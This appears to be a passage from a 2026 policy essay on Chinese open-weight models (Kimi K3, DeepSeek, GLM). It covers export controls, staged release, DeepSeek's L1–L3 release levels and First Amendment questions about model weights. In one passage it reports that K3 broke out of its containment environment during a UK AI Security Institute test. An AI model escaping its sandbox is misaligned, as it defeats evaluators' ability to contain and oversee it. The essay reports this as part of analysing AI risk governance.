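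A hosting rule could protect an American bank from a faulty or hijacked model, and putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get chips for its next model. But neither would stop a hacker in another country from using K3. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that a ban would leave the cyber threat in place, put American researchers at a disadvantage and damage safety talks with Beijing. The argument is convincing about misuse, but banning Chinese models from sensitive American systems could still make sense as protection against planted faults.

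There doesn't seem to have been a general ban. In October Z.ai was still offering its models through Amazon's cloud service. It is unclear whether the White House decided to require tests of Chinese models. CAISI has tested several of them after their developers had published the weights, so the results could be used to warn users but not to stop the release.

The US government had just shown how much more power it has over a closed model than over an open one. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Fable was back in use by the time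 Hugging Face investigated its break-in in July. A government can therefore stop a hosted model within days, and customers who depend on one can lose it through no fault of their own.

### The July letters

Twenty-five companies published a letter on 24 July urging the government not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter, and the number of signatories reportedly doubled within a day. New signatories included OpenAI, Google, AMD, Cisco, Cloudflare and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The companies argued that open weights help innovation and security research and let customers run AI on private infrastructure.

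The signatories also had commercial reasons. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, and Cloudflare can earn money by hosting models that other companies paid to train. OpenAI and Google mostly sell closed models but also publish open-weight ones. OpenAI signed even though not everyone there was relaxed about Chinese competition. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called the Chinese models "full AI communism", meaning that governments would supply AI as public infrastructure rather than leave it to the market.

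A separate coalition of 200 smaller technology companies wrote to officials that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading. Suhail Doshi, a start-up founder, said that regulation would be "great for Anthropic", because everyone would have to buy from it.

Anthropic had not signed the July letter when Digital Trends reported on it, and neither had Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic but also hosts Chinese models. Not signing doesn't mean that a company supports a ban. Anthropic's public complaints about Chinese developers have mostly concerned their access to advanced chips and their use of fake accounts to copy Claude. Those complaints support targeted controls on chip sales and distillation, which would leave people free to download existing models. Such controls would also protect Anthropic's business, so Anthropic has a commercial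 interest in its position, just as Nvidia does.

In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives added a military argument for restrictions when they reported that the Chinese armed forces had tried to buy systems based on DeepSeek and other Chinese models. The report is a good reason to watch Chinese developers closely but a weak one for banning their models in the United States, since the Chinese armed forces would still use them.

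### China's draft export rules

Chinese officials have been worrying about the same models leaving the country. In July, President Xi Jinping said countries must "encourage open source and openness", which many took as a promise that the releases would continue. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* pointed out that he also called for "security and controllability".

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions that require a licence. The main AI rules appear in accounts by the journalists Ding and Anderson, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times,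 and in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* from The Straits Times.

| AI technology | Proposed treatment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tools able to attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or to threaten military targets | Export ban | Ding and Anderson |
| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Export ban | Global Times |
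| Weights and source code of certain models with at least 2 trillion weights, or in the world's top 10 on measures such as performance, use and safety | Export licence | The Straits Times |
| Open-source technology already in the public domain | No control | The Straits Times |

The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and to keep AI under human control. It may also want leverage over other countries. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that other countries need from China, such as rare-earth processing, and says AI models are now being added to it.

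The draft is hard to apply to open weights. K3 is over the size limit, but its weights are already public. If Moonshot uploads its next model of that size to an American website, that could count as an export. The ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. If officials grant these to everyone, they will know what is leaving the country but won't stop it. They could also grant them only selectively, which could end the release of China's largest models without an announced ban on open weights.

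Chinese companies felt some effects immediately. Since 16 October they have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions, and suggests the ministry wants better information before it decides what to license. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft leaves some online services outside the controls on large models. A Chinese developer might therefore find it easier to sell foreigners access to a model than to give them the weights.

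Size is also a poor measure of danger, since GLM-5.2 is well under the limit but good at hacking. The ban on attack tools seems better targeted, but officials would have to decide when a general programming model counts as an attack tool.

The rules would not keep these systems from the Chinese armed forces, which don't need to import them. An export ban would therefore offer little protection to a foreign ministry targeted by Chinese hackers. It would offer more protection against criminals and terrorists outside China, as long as the model had not already leaked. The ministries allowed a month for comments on the rules, and Ding and Anderson still described them as a draft in November.

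### Weaker models and withheld weights

Some Chinese developers changed their releases before any rule required them to. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. It may have done so for safety, but withholding the weights also lets Alibaba keep the revenue from hosting the model.

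Moonshot had particular reason to be cautious because K3 broke out of its containment environment during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. K3 didn't try to attack other companies' websites, but the researchers said it lacked cybersecurity controls. Moonshot could make K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, safer, but an attacker who finds it unhelpful can go back to K3.

How long the reductions will last in the newer models is also uncertain and depends on whether the developers filtered information out of the training data or only trained the finished models not to output it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering the data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". The developers say they improved the models' defensive skills while reducing the offensive ones, but outsiders need to test that claim.

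Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3 in August. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access to its hosted service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. It also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Staged release still brings the benefits of openness eventually, and it gives defenders who act quickly some time to fix the weaknesses the model can find.

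The most detailed argument for this approach is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Z.ai, which profits from open-weight models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Even so, the framework recommends stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, with an ability counting as dangerous at a lower level, because nobody can supervise the use of downloaded copies. It calls for suspending a release that crosses a red line, meaning an outcome the developer considers unacceptable.

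### DeepSeek's conditions for withholding weights

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. This was a large change from a year earlier, when the company published no safety tests with its V3.2 model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that if the company had really skipped the tests, that was extremely irresponsible. Such omissions were common in China. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, cites an October 2026 count by the research company SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers.

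The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek will judge each model separately in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face restrictions if it is unusually good at hacking. The three levels below follow the summary in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* ("DeepSeek publishes a document on controlling open-source AI risks").

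| Level | The model's ability | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Publication allowed |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's best | After a red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails and explicit approval; DeepSeek also has to consider a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the world's best | Only if DeepSeek can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin of safety below its red lines |

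A model approved for DeepSeek's website needs separate approval before its weights can be published. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test models it may release for download with its online service's protections switched off. If a model fails at L3, the company can delay it, substitute another version or limit some of its abilities, according to the Russian edition of *Inc.* DeepSeek has not said that it will keep any particular model closed.

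The weakness is in L1, which depends entirely on what other companies have published. Suppose DeepSeek sets its red line for hacking at 80 points on some test. If a rival publishes a model that scores 84, a DeepSeek model that scores 82 falls into L1, so DeepSeek may publish it without a red-line analysis even though it is over the line. DeepSeek could reply that the marginal risk is small, but if every developer follows the same rule, the least careful one sets the limit for all of them.

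The levels also depend on accurate measurements, and DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro much closer to the leading American models than CAISI's did. Until now, the company had an incentive to report a small gap. Under the new policy, a small gap could put a model in L3, so DeepSeek may now prefer to emphasise how far behind it is. Outsiders can check the scores once the weights are public, but by then the release can't be reversed.

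DeepSeek also acknowledges that its red lines are based mainly on expert judgment, and it has not promised to publish the safety margin that would justify an L3 release. Publishing the policy is a real improvement over saying nothing, but outsiders will have to trust the company to follow its own rules.

### What still works after publication

Some controls apply only to the developer and become ineffective once the weights are public. Others apply to the equipment and services that people need to use a model or to do harm with its help.

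| Control | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Release rules, such as required tests or licences | Can delay the weights or keep them private | No effect on that model, though they can cover the next one |
| Websites that share models | Can refuse to carry a model | Can remove the model and its altered versions, but not private copies |
| Cloud companies | Can check who is training large models | Can check customers or refuse to run the model, but only on their own machines |
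| Chip controls | Can slow the training of new models | Can limit who runs very large models, but hardly affect small ones |
| Defences outside AI, such as software repairs and checks on orders for DNA | Reduce the harm from any model | Work as well as before |

Özcan and colleagues argue for tiered release because nobody can contain a model after publication. The strictest controls do belong before release, but some can still work afterwards if the model is as large as K3. A criminal who needs 20 expensive chips probably has to rent them, and the rental company can ask for identification. This check won't stop an army with its own data centre, and it will no longer work if someone uses K3's answers to train a much smaller model, as Chinese military researchers did with GPT-3.5.

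Moonshot's licence gives American officials another way to restrict Kimi K3, because they can block the company's agreements with cloud companies. They would have less to block if a developer published under a permissive licence, as DeepSeek did with R1. In both cases, the restrictions would mostly affect customers who obey the law.

Developers may eventually have better options. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai describes encrypted weights that run only on authorised chips, and models that store dangerous knowledge in a separate part that the developer does not release. Nobody has shown that either works in a model the size of K3.

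### The free-speech objection

American law makes it hard for the government to stop people from publishing weights. Export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain freely, so the Commerce Department could restrict access to Fable much more easily than it could restrict a model whose weights are published. The government could try to change the rules, but a developer could then challenge the new rules under the First Amendment.

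The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption programs online, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the requirement violated his freedom of speech. It then withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court reached a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

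Weights are harder to defend as speech, since nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers as an argument. Researchers learn from them, but most people download a model to use it. The government would probably cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. No court seems to have decided whether model weights count as speech.

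A ban on publishing all powerful models would probably be vulnerable in court, because it would cover many harmless uses and the government would struggle to show that nothing narrower would work. An order against one model would have a much better chance if the government had good evidence that the model helps novices make a biological weapon. The government would still have to act early. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

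Moonshot is a foreign company, so it can't claim First Amendment rights for what it does abroad. But Americans who want to download K3 can argue that they have a right to receive it, which the Supreme Court recognised for foreign political mail in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). That right has limits, and in January 2025 the Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mainly because of the data the app collected about Americans. That reasoning would apply poorly to K3, because an open-weight model on a user's own computer doesn't send data to China.

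Sanctions might face another obstacle, because the main law behind them exempts "informational materials" and a court would have to decide whether weights qualify. Judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Limits on selling chips or renting out computing power raise much weaker speech objections, since they restrict a commercial service and leave people free to publish.
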